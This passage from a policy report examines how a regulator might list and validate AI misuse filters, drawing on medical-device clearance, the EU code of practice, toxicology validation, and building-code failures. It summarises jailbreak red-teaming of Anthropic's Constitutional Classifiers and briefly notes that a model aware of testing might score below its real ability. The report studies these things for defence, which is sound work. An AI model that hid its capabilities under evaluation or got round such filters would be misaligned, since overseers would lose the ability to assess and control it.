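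The approach is more practical when the requirement is broken into specific objectives. The EU's voluntary code for developers of advanced AI models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), does this for security by listing objectives, each with a measure for achieving it. One objective is to prevent unauthorised copying of a model's weights to unmanaged devices, and the measure is to control access to every device that stores them, with alerts for suspicious copying. A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitute in a report to the regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, includes a recital that recommends considering such alternatives for wider adoption if they achieve equal or better results more efficiently. The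 AI Act has an "at least equivalent" test for companies that depart from the Commission's technical specifications.

### How small differences add up

Suppose a simpler version of the entry lists a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests, and a close match may be up to 2 percentage points worse. A developer updates its filter five times, and each update uses the full allowance. The final filter's block rate depends on which version the regulator compares each update with.

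| Update | Lowest blocking rate if each version is compared with the one before | Harmful requests let through, out of 2,000 | Lowest blocking rate if each version is compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 100 | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 140 | 93% |
| 2 | 91% | 180 | 93% |
| 3 | 89% | 220 | 93% |
| 4 | 87% | 260 | 93% |
| 5 | 85% | 300 | 93% |

If the regulator compares each version only with the one before it, the filter's failure rate triples from 5% to 15% even though every update passes. Comparing every version with the original entry keeps the rate at or below 7%, however many updates there are.

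The allowance also permits a large increase in failures. A drop from 95% to 93% means 40% more failures. If the listed filter blocked 99%, as in the fuller entry, the same 2-point drop would triple them. The rule should therefore limit the percentage increase in failures. An allowance of 10% more failures would let a 5% failure rate rise to 5.5%. The rule would still need to compare each new version with a fixed baseline, because five successive increases of 10% would bring the rate to about 8%. Some of the measured gap between two versions may also be statistical error.

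Kentucky's rules prevent this kind of drift by allowing modifications only to methods that EPA currently approves, so a laboratory cannot use its own modified version as a new starting point. The federal rule for air-pollution monitors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Modification of a reference or equivalent method* (2024), instead requires anyone who sells an approved monitor to tell EPA about every intended change to its design, construction or operating procedures before making it. EPA then has 90 days to decide whether the approval still applies. This notice lets the regulator see a series of small changes as they happen, but it prevents drift only if the regulator compares each change with the original.

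A fixed comparison doesn't prevent drift in anything the regulator doesn't measure. If successive versions of the filter get worse at handling long conversations, but the test contains only single questions, the score will stay at 95%.

### Substantial equivalence for medical devices

The best-known example of chained comparison is the 510(k) route for US medical devices, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market this way. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

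The predicate may itself have reached the market through a 510(k) that relied on an older device, and so on back to products sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress gave FDA broad powers to review devices. FDA had generally never assessed those early products for safety, so a device could be equivalent to a long series of predecessors without anyone having tested whether the first one was safe.

In 2005 FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, without requiring a clinical trial. Its metal ball rubbed against a metal cup, which could release cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled it and a related implant in August 2010, after surgeons had fitted about 93,000 of them worldwide. In the joint registry for England and Wales, about one patient in eight had needed a repeat operation within five years. In the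 *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the hip's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades, back to metal-on-metal designs that surgeons had largely abandoned.

With the hip, unlike the filter, nobody measured a small, acceptable loss of performance at each step. Reviewers mostly compared designs and laboratory tests, and the failure appeared only after years inside patients. Comparing the ASR XL with its earliest predecessor would not have solved this, because that device was poor too, and a fixed reference protects the public only if someone has properly tested it.

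The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, reviewed the 510(k) route at FDA's request. In July 2011 it concluded that a process based on equivalence could not reliably establish that devices were safe and effective. It recommended that FDA design a replacement instead of trying to repair the process, though it did not claim that the devices already on the market were unsafe. FDA declined to abandon the route but tightened it over the following years:

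- In 2014 it ruled out "split predicates", in which a manufacturer takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another.
- In 2016 it required full approval applications for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, which ended the 510(k) route for them.
- In 2019 it opened an optional path for certain well-understood devices, whose makers can show that they meet performance criteria set by FDA instead of comparing them directly with a predicate.
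- In 2023 it proposed that manufacturers avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or a recall caused by their design.

The 2019 change brings the 510(k) route closer to a list of accepted methods, because products are compared with a published target that stays the same when new products enter the market.

The main argument for the 510(k) route is that it lets manufacturers improve familiar products quickly. In 1996 the US Supreme Court cited estimates that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review and 1,200 on a full approval. Requiring a new clinical trial for every redesigned syringe would make little sense.

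The safety record is harder to interpret. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which FDA considered the device potentially life-threatening or very hazardous. They found that 80 of the devices had come through 510(k) and 21 through full approval. The law professor Ralph Hall found that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions over the same period had not led to such a recall. Both can be true because FDA clears thousands of devices a year through 510(k) and fully approves only a few dozen. Neither finding settles how safe 510(k) devices are, because recalls depend on someone noticing the harm, and the hips took five years to recall.

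Clearance by similarity also gives manufacturers less legal protection than full approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a device cleared through 510(k), partly because FDA had reviewed the device's equivalence rather than its safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that full approval bars many such claims. A legislature regulating AI could make the same distinction, with a conclusive presumption for the exact listed filter and a rebuttable one for a close match. Developers could then adapt the filter without losing all protection, and victims could still challenge a poorly tested adaptation.

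### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU code also applies a close-match rule to whole AI models. Developers that sign it commit to assessing "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or people losing control of a model. They can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed.

The comparison starts with a safe reference model, and the developer makes it separately for each risk. According to Samwald and colleagues, a model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

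- The developer has completed a full risk assessment of the model, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A model that was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 does not need to have gone through any of this.
- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer can rely on the same assumption only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
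- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

A new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three more:

- The developer does not foresee a materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark (a quick standard test of capability). The developer may ignore negligible measurement error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
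- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

Where the developer is uncertain about the scores or the models' characteristics, it must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin.

The developer of a qualifying model is exempt from several duties. It doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release. Kodama and Chen (2026) also note this exemption in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, their guide for laboratory staff. After release, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model. It can skip publishing a summary of its report on the model and, if all its models qualify, a summary of its general safety framework. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the report updates that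 its most capable models would otherwise need every six months. It must still itself test the model, maintain its safeguards, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office why the model meets the conditions.

All of these exemptions reduce what outsiders can see or check. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the limits on publication for this reason. The developer first judges whether its model is similar enough, and if it decides that it is, it can skip the independent evaluators who might have disagreed. The AI Office can still challenge the developer's explanation, but it would rely mostly on the developer's own tests.

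The rule makes most sense for a family of models released together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, describes the clause as "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that simultaneously trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small versions of Anthropic's Claude. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may not need to repeat all the same work for Sonnet. A smaller model with the same safeguards will often pose less risk, and the evaluators' time is better spent on the largest one.

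The code offers some protection against the drift that affected 510(k). A reference model that entered the market after the code's publication must have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped parts of it because of its similarity to another would therefore seem not to qualify as a reference itself, although the code has no express rule on this. The protection is weaker for models marketed before July 2025, which developers can use as references without ever having assessed them under the code. This exception resembles FDA's treatment of devices from before 1976. The limit on benchmark scores limits the harm, since an old model can serve as a reference only for new ones that are about as capable or less so.

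Under the code, if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped for the models that relied on it. Under 510(k), by contrast, recalling a predicate does not automatically reopen the clearances that depended on it. Six months is still a long time for a model that millions of people may be using, but the developer must also update its report when its safety justification is materially undermined, which should shorten the delay in serious cases.

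### The same filter on a more capable model

A developer may keep its filter exactly as listed and put it in front of a much more capable model. Under a test that looks only at the method, nothing has changed. But the harm that gets through depends on both the filter and the model. A rough estimate is

harm = *N* × *m* × *h*

where *N* is the number of harmful requests, *m* is the share that gets past the filter, and *h* is the average harm that one answer makes possible. If *m* stays at 5% and the new model's answers are three times as useful to an attacker, the expected harm triples. To keep it constant, the filter would have to let through only about 1.7% of requests, which means blocking more than 98%.

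Even this estimate may be too optimistic. It assumes *h* grows smoothly, but a model that moves from repeating textbook facts to solving the problems that stop an amateur in the laboratory creates a new danger. The filter may also perform worse, because a stronger model can understand coded or fragmented requests that the older model would have failed to answer, and the small model that acts as the filter might not recognise them.

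The EU code avoids much of this problem by allowing exemptions mainly when capability stays level or falls. This approach depends on benchmark scores that reflect what a model can do, but a model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) could score below its actual ability. A less capable model can also be more dangerous if it refuses harmful requests less reliably, so the code requires developers to compare tendencies and safeguards as well as scores.

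For a list of methods, the regulator could require that a developer's filter match the original entry and that the model behind it score no higher on specified biology tests than the models for which the regulator had evidence. A developer whose model exceeded that score would need new evidence, even if the filter were unchanged. Each company's newest flagship model would exceed it most often, so close-match protection would mainly help with smaller models and minor updates.

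## What evidence should a method need before it is listed?

Toxicologists have worked on this problem for decades. Regulators traditionally relied on animal tests to find out whether a chemical burns skin or causes cancer. Anyone who wants to replace such a test, for instance with one on a model of human skin, has to show that the substitute is good enough to base decisions on. In 1996 a workshop in Solna, Sweden, agreed on eight principles for judging new tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expanded them into detailed advice for its member countries in its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005). ICCVAM, a committee of 17 US federal agencies, set out a more flexible approach in *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (2024). The OECD is now revising its document, partly to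 clarify when a test is ready for validation, according to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a conference notice from the European toxicology society ESTIV.

Validation in this field means showing that a test is reliable and relevant for a specific purpose. Like a toxicity test, the hypothetical biological-weapons filter sorts things into harmful and harmless, but a regulator would have to validate both the filter and the test that produced its score.

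### Reliability, relevance and scope of validity

The OECD defines reliability as the extent to which a test repeated with the same protocol gives the same results over time, both within one laboratory and across several. Three or four laboratories are often sufficient to check agreement between laboratories. Some tests have performed well for their developers but worse in a validation study, which exposed previously unknown limits.

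For the filter, reliability within a laboratory means the developer gets about the same blocking rate each time it repeats the test, even though the model's answers vary partly at random. Reliability between laboratories means another company can install the filter from the written entry and get a similar rate. This would expose any setting that the developer's engineers took for granted and left out. Both checks need consistent scoring, which is easy when the model flatly refuses but difficult when its answer is half-helpful.

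The OECD also recommends labelling the chemicals sent to laboratories with codes, so that staff don't know which ones are supposed to be toxic, and deciding before the study how much variation is acceptable. The test requests in the invented entry are already secret, and an AI regulator could also hide from the scorers which answers came from a filtered model.

A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI models, recounts how an American drug company's laboratory cleared a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The laboratory's checks lacked what the OECD calls relevance, a meaningful relationship between what a test measures and the harm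 that regulators want to prevent.

If a filter is tested only on requests for facts from school textbooks, a high blocking rate shows little about whether it prevents help with a biological weapon. The test requests have to resemble those an attacker would need answered. The test must also include harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score. A new test should not always have to agree with an older one. ICCVAM notes that rabbits' eyes differ from human eyes, and wants regulators to accept that a new test may give better information than the animal test it replaces. Similarly, a new filter test that produces lower scores than an established benchmark may be a better test.

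The OECD calls a test's scope of validity its "applicability domain", meaning the classes of chemicals and the range of responses for which the test works reliably. ICCVAM prefers tests with a known biological mechanism, because a test without one may be dependable only within the narrow limits of the data used to validate it. The filter has no known mechanism, so its scope should stay close to the models, languages, subjects and conversation lengths that someone has tested. ICCVAM also treats confidence in a test as changing with experience, rather than as settled once the test is "validated".

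### How many trials are enough?

A filter that blocks every one of *n* harmful requests probably still has some failure rate, *p*. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Blocking all of 300 requests therefore shows a failure rate below about 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

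The invented entry is less strict by this standard than it looks. A filter passes with up to 20 failures in 2,000 requests, a measured rate of 1%, so a filter with a true failure rate of 1.2% would pass about one time in four. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a regulator could allow at most 12 failures.

These calculations assume that each attempt is independent, which is rarely true when people attack a filter. A tester usually tries variations on one idea, which tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per tester and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts by the same tester. For 30 testers who make 100 attempts each, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Their 3,000 attempts provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, and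 the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

| Testers | Attempts each | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 10.9 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 297 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 10 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Having the same 30 people make ten times as many attempts barely improves the result, while spreading the same total number of attempts across 300 people improves it greatly. A regulator should therefore ask how many people attacked the filter, and how varied their approaches were, before it looks at the number of attempts. It would also need a value for *ρ* from earlier exercises, because a test with no failures can't be used to estimate *ρ*.

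Neither 0.1% nor 1.1% is an upper limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed. Both figures apply to requests like those in the test, whereas an attacker searches for the unusual requests that get through, learns from each refusal and can share whatever works. Even without learning from refusals, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts at a failure rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Published defences have often failed under adaptive testing, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that no defence is perfectly robust.

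The bounds also don't carry over to another model, because the trials measure a filter and a model together.

Drug regulators have an easier task. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that they usually know which side effects to look for, such as liver damage, and that many of these can occur in trials often enough for standard statistics to work. For a filter, the regulator should treat the statistical bound as a minimum requirement and also ask how long skilled people need to defeat the filter.

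### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as a candidate

Anthropic has published evidence of both kinds for a filter much like the invented one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers, AI models trained to recognise harmful text. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic used a language model to generate training examples from this list, so it can adapt the classifiers to a new threat by editing the list and retraining them.

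The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because an amateur would need dependable help with many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong.

For the main test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that organises paid security testing. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted as a success if an AI grader, using a list of expected details, scored it at least half as high as an unrestricted model's answers.

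None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions to that standard, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester answered six across all their reports.

However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built improved classifiers for chemical weapons and tested them automatically on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques kept out of the training data. The protected model blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

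The long human test and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems, and a regulator should not combine them in one entry. The 95% figure is also less certain than the sample size suggests. Sharma and colleagues calculated its margin of error as if the attempts were independent, but all of them targeted the same ten questions and many used the same techniques.

The exercise revealed two problems with testing. First, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an installation error that let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Another company could easily make a similar mistake when installing a listed filter. Second, Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful testers had mostly exploited the scoring system instead of defeating the classifiers. This suggests that the filter was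 somewhat better than its scores, and that the scores were an imperfect measure of dangerous help.

To connect the scores to real harm, Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a weapons project with many steps. They assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, so the true chance could be considerably higher. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration, and a regulator would need better evidence that the scores are related to real harm.

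Cunningham and colleagues describe later versions of the system. After further testing revealed two types of weakness in the original design, Anthropic switched to a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, and then reduced the computing power the system needed. In the table, an attack is a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight questions and scored at least half as high as an unprotected model.

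| System | Model protected | Serious failures | Test queries | Computing overhead (original design = 100%) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, later implementation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for requests and answers | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that refers suspicious cases to a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
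| Final system in the paper | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The large reduction in cost matters because developers are more likely to keep a cheap safeguard switched on. The gain in security is less clear. The final system failed once in 198,000 queries, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate of almost zero to 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the original design's rate of 0.019 per thousand. The protected models and some of the questions and payments also changed between versions.

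No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that got the third system in the table to answer in as much detail as an unprotected model. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. One group's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a more capable group could do.

Other developers would also find the final system difficult to copy. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity instead of its words. Each developer would have to train a new probe for its own model, and the evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not show how well that probe worked.

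### Four grades of evidence

A regulator could list methods supported by different amounts of evidence if it grades them and gives less legal protection to those with weaker evidence. The legal effects below are one possible arrangement.

| Grade | Evidence | Scope of the entry | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden requests and adaptive human attacks on one model | That model and minor updates | Evidence that a court may weigh |
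| 2 | The same tests on models from several developers | Models similar to those tested | Rebuttable presumption against the regulator only |
| 3 | Independent teams install the method from its entry and repeat the tests | Developers who reproduce the required score | Rebuttable presumption in private lawsuits as well |
| 4 | Monitoring in ordinary use for a stated period | The uses monitored | The strongest protection the legislature allows |

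On the published evidence, Anthropic's final system would come close to grade 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, in one analysis, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining classifiers by minimising successful attacks on their test set. This probably made little difference, since equal weights worked nearly as well for the best combination, but a regulator should require a fresh test set.

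To reach grade 2, a method has to work on models that different companies have trained in different ways. Tests on three or four versions of Claude don't meet this condition, because Anthropic trained them all. For a safeguard like the probe, which every developer must train for itself, the entry could specify a recipe and a required score. The OECD does something similar for new tests that closely resemble an accepted one, setting out the essential components, a minimum list of reference chemicals and the accuracy the new test must achieve. Any chemicals added to that list should not be ones the developer used to design the test.

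Replication for grade 3 should include both the original attacks and new ones. The regulator also has to know about every test, so that it can enforce a rule like EPA's against submitting only the best of several data sets. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies have trouble hiding trials because they must register experimental drugs with the FDA, and because clinics and funding bodies are also involved. AI developers can test a filter privately, so the regulator could require them to register each test before it starts and report every result.

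Monitoring shows how well the filter works with real users, and whether a model behaves differently when it doesn't detect a test. But developers can't use a filter to count the attacks it misses. If staff check 3,000 random conversations and find no harmful answers, the upper bound is 0.1% of conversations, which could still mean 100,000 harmful ones a month on a service with 100 million monthly conversations. Staff would learn more by focusing on conversations that the filter almost blocked, or by running a newer classifier over stored conversations. Both would require developers to keep and examine private data.

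A long record of use without disaster is weaker evidence than it seems. OECD members accept many older toxicity tests based on their record, without formal validation, but people use those tests all the time and can check many of the results. Attempts to build biological weapons are so rare that a year without an attack would be almost no evidence that an AI developer's filter against such attempts works.

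### Who pays, and who may see the data

Under the OECD's guidance, governments, international bodies or companies can sponsor a validation study. A sponsor should have safeguards against conflicts of interest, and if it doesn't, the people who oversee the study should have no personal or financial stake in the outcome. For an AI safeguard, it seems fair to charge the applicant for the study because it stands to gain legal protection, but the regulator should choose the testers.

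Another problem with grades 2 and 3 is that the first applicant would pay for evidence that its competitors could use. The regulator could charge each later user of the method a share of the cost. Public money makes most sense for the hidden test requests, because every applicant needs them and the regulator must keep replacing them as developers learn what they contain.

The budget also affects what a test can find. Anthropic paid testers $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers with larger incentives might have found stronger attacks. A regulator concerned about hostile governments or well-funded criminals should specify how skilled the testers must be and how long they must work, as well as the number of attempts.

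The OECD wants a test's protocol to be public and all supporting data to be open to expert review. A filter's dossier cannot be as open, because it contains successful attacks and possibly dangerous answers. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system for security reasons. The dossier could have a public and a confidential version, like the NRC's topical reports. The public version could include the scores and the hours of testing. The regulator's staff and security-cleared reviewers would see everything, including the failures. Developers who adopt the method would get what they need to install it safely.

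Toxicologists already handle some information this way. Laboratories that test coded chemicals may receive the safety data for each one in a sealed envelope. Staff may open an envelope only in an emergency, and must then explain in writing why they did. For AI, *Certified Safe* recommends that the regulator establish strong information and personnel security, partly to protect companies' commercial secrets. Government testers could do some of the confidential work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, have already attacked versions of Anthropic's system, as has FAR.AI, a research organisation.

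Secrecy is harder to defend if it leaves one company in control of a listed method. The OECD does not issue test guidelines that require a unique patented instrument, partly to avoid giving a private company a monopoly. Instead, it can describe the method in general terms and set performance standards that rival versions must meet. An AI regulator could do the same for a filter whose training data the developer will not share.

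### Is provisional listing justified?

A filter may become obsolete before anyone finishes validating it. ICCVAM acknowledges that the older process for validating toxicity tests has often been lengthy and expensive, and Anthropic went from its first published classifiers to a much cheaper system in about a year. Toxicologists also have a precedent for acting on incomplete evidence. The OECD recommends periodically reviewing the status of tests that are reliable but whose relevance scientists have only partly established.

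The case for listing methods quickly is weaker than the case for approving medicines quickly, though. Patients generally cannot get a new drug until a regulator approves it, whereas a developer can lawfully use an unlisted filter if the list is optional. A delay leaves the developer with somewhat less legal certainty but doesn't prevent it from protecting the public. If provisional listing also restricts lawsuits, people harmed by a failure could lose their claims because the developer used a listed method that nobody had fully tested.

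The best argument for provisional listing is that it could help produce the missing evidence. A regulator cannot collect data on several developers' models until several developers try the method, and they may not do so without some advantage. The advantage can be modest, such as a smaller penalty for a developer that used the method properly and reported its failures. Victims' claims would not be affected.

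On those terms, provisional listing seems reasonable for a method that has grade 1 evidence. The entry should name the models it covers and expire after perhaps 12 months unless the method reaches grade 2. Developers who rely on the method should have to share all their test results with the regulator. A method should not qualify if its only evidence is a high score on a test whose relevance nobody has examined, because its users could spend the year collecting more such scores without examining whether the test is relevant.

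## How have lists and safe harbours worked in other industries?

A list can fail because the regulator approved a bad method, because people used a good method where it did not apply, because nobody checked their work, or because the evidence went out of date. New Zealand's leaky homes and the Grenfell Tower fire in London each involved several of these causes, and official inquiries investigated both in detail. In the United States, a safe harbour for health data has mostly worked against the attacks it was designed to prevent, but there is too little evidence to judge another for cybersecurity.

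### New Zealand's leaky homes

On 1 January 1993 New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a code of performance requirements. Walls and roofs, for example, had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness", and a house's structural frame had to last at least 50 years. The regulator, the Building Industry Authority (BIA), published "acceptable solutions" that councils had to treat as meeting the code. A builder could instead propose an "alternative solution", which the council could approve if it was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the design complied. Private certifiers competed with councils for some of this work.

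On 28 February 1998, BIA's list began to include untreated pine for house frames, according to Standards New Zealand's *Key historical dates for timber treatment regimes*. For about forty years, builders had used pine treated with preservatives, most often boron. The treatment was officially meant to stop wood-boring insects, but boron also slows rot. *Changing Regulations for Treated Framing in New Zealand* (Drysdale, 2004) describes how a large timber company promoted untreated, kiln-dried pine, which cost less and avoided chemicals. The debate was almost entirely about insects, and there was good evidence that they disliked dry, smooth timber. A standards committee accepted the new timber in 1995 over the objections of two representatives of Forest Research, a research institute, according to the NZ Herald's *The untreated timber debate*. The standard, which BIA adopted as part of an acceptable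 solution, required the wood's moisture content to stay at or below 18% in use.

Meanwhile, Mediterranean-style houses with smooth plaster walls, balconies and no eaves had become popular. Many of these houses had no gap behind the cladding to let water drain, so rain that got in through a crack or a badly sealed window stayed there and rotted the frame. Owners commonly noticed the damage after five to seven years, though the official inquiry found frames that had largely rotted within two.

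The cladding mostly reached the market as an alternative solution. BIA's original list entry on external moisture gave only nominal coverage to three types of cladding, according to an opinion article in Building Today. The houses therefore combined a listed frame with unlisted cladding. The frame was accepted on the condition that it stay dry, which depended on cladding that the timber entry did not control. The code also required cladding to last only 15 years, so a frame would have to survive two or three replacements of the cladding.

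BIA appointed three people to investigate. In *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) blamed a breakdown across the industry, including poor design, unskilled work, and sites with more than 50 subcontractors where nobody took overall responsibility. Untreated timber made the leaks much more destructive, though it did not cause them. Drysdale thinks boron would have prevented, limited or slowed the decay.

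The list contributed in other ways. Hunn and colleagues explained in an October 2002 addendum that BIA's documents on moisture and durability had little detail and no measurable criteria. One clause accepted sealants for weatherproofing joints, and builders widely adopted this method without considering the rest of the wall. Hunn and colleagues saw much damage that they attributed to this reliance on sealants.

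BIA could also accredit products, and councils and certifiers that accepted an accredited product were protected from legal liability. By 2002 it had granted only 11 accreditations, none for cladding. Manufacturers told the inquiry that the process was slow, expensive and of no commercial benefit, because councils already accepted private "appraisals" from organisations such as BRANZ, the national building research association. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific tests of whether the walls kept water out.

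The inquiry found little difference between the work of the private certifiers, who depended on builders for their fees, and that of the councils, and did not consider either group a fundamental cause. Both accepted drawings with too little detail and carried out too few inspections. The inquiry heard several times that the market level of fees would not pay for more. Public inspectors also had poor incentives. Some councils measured their staff by how quickly they issued consents, though competition may have encouraged this.

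Builders who wanted to return to treated timber could not always get it, because some producers had scrapped their boron equipment. Some suppliers instead sold pine treated only with permethrin, an insecticide. This timber met the same treatment class, which covered only insects, but it lacked the property that homeowners needed. According to Drysdale, some suppliers coloured it pink or red, and customers mistook it for the boron-treated timber they remembered.

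Estimates of the cost rose steeply. Hunn and colleagues suggested NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million for repairs to apartments built over the previous decade. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes of all kinds were affected. Its consensus estimate was 42,000 homes, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices. According to Building Today's *Weathertightness*, an expert panel had supported the highest number, at a cost of almost NZ$23 billion, but PwC called this "the extreme view".

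These figures do not measure the net cost of the 1993 reform. In *Regulating the Building Industry*, the economist Brent Layton converts PwC's consensus figure to 1991 prices, discounts future repairs at 8% a year, and subtracts taxes and the cost of leaks that would probably have occurred under the old rules. He then adds an allowance for other buildings and arrives at about NZ$1.4 billion, roughly 1.8% of the value of everything built from 1993 to 2005. A modest gain in productivity could therefore have paid for it. His comparison is too favourable to the reform because he discounts the repairs but not the value of the buildings. If both are discounted and construction was spread evenly over the period, the reform needed a productivity gain of about 3.5% to cover its cost. Neither percentage includes illness or distress.

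Courts held councils responsible alongside builders and designers, and councils were often the only defendants with any money left. The government later offered owners a scheme in which it and the council would each pay 25% of approved repair costs. Layton notes that no court had found BIA itself liable.

Signs of decay had appeared by 1999, but BIA did not end the general acceptance of untreated frames until April 2004. Owners who already had consent could use the timber for another year. BIA still accepted untreated timber for the outer walls of single-storey houses with eaves, brick cladding and a drained, ventilated gap. This narrower entry was probably better than a complete ban, because it specified the kind of wall in which the timber would stay dry.

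BIA also wrote a much fuller entry on external moisture. BRANZ has since acknowledged that many of the entry's details were based on existing systems or expert opinion because rigorous data was lacking. It also says that buildings constructed since 2005 may have problems.

### Grenfell Tower and Approved Document B

England's Building Regulations require a building's external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Approved Document B is the government's guidance on how to do this. Under the Building Act 1984, following the guidance counts in a person's favour in court and departing from it counts against them, but neither decides the case. The legal effect was much weaker than in New Zealand, where compliance with an acceptable solution was conclusive.

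For buildings over 18 metres tall, the document recommended that the outer surface reach Class 0, a grade based largely on small laboratory tests of how a material's surface responds to fire. Insulation had to be of "limited combustibility". A builder could instead burn a large sample of the complete wall and show that the fire did not spread too far.

The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, finished in 2016. Contractors covered the concrete with panels of two thin aluminium sheets around a polyethylene core, and put combustible foam insulation behind most of them. The panels had a private certificate that associated them with Class 0. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the cladding and over the building, and 72 people died.

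The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded in 2019 that the tower's walls did not comply with the regulations. Its *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, examined how they came to be built. It found that many people in the industry treated Approved Document B as a definitive statement of what the law required, although it was written as guidance. Designers and contractors asked whether a product had the right classification, and often did not ask whether the finished wall would resist fire. A busy architect could use a classification far more easily than a word like "adequately".

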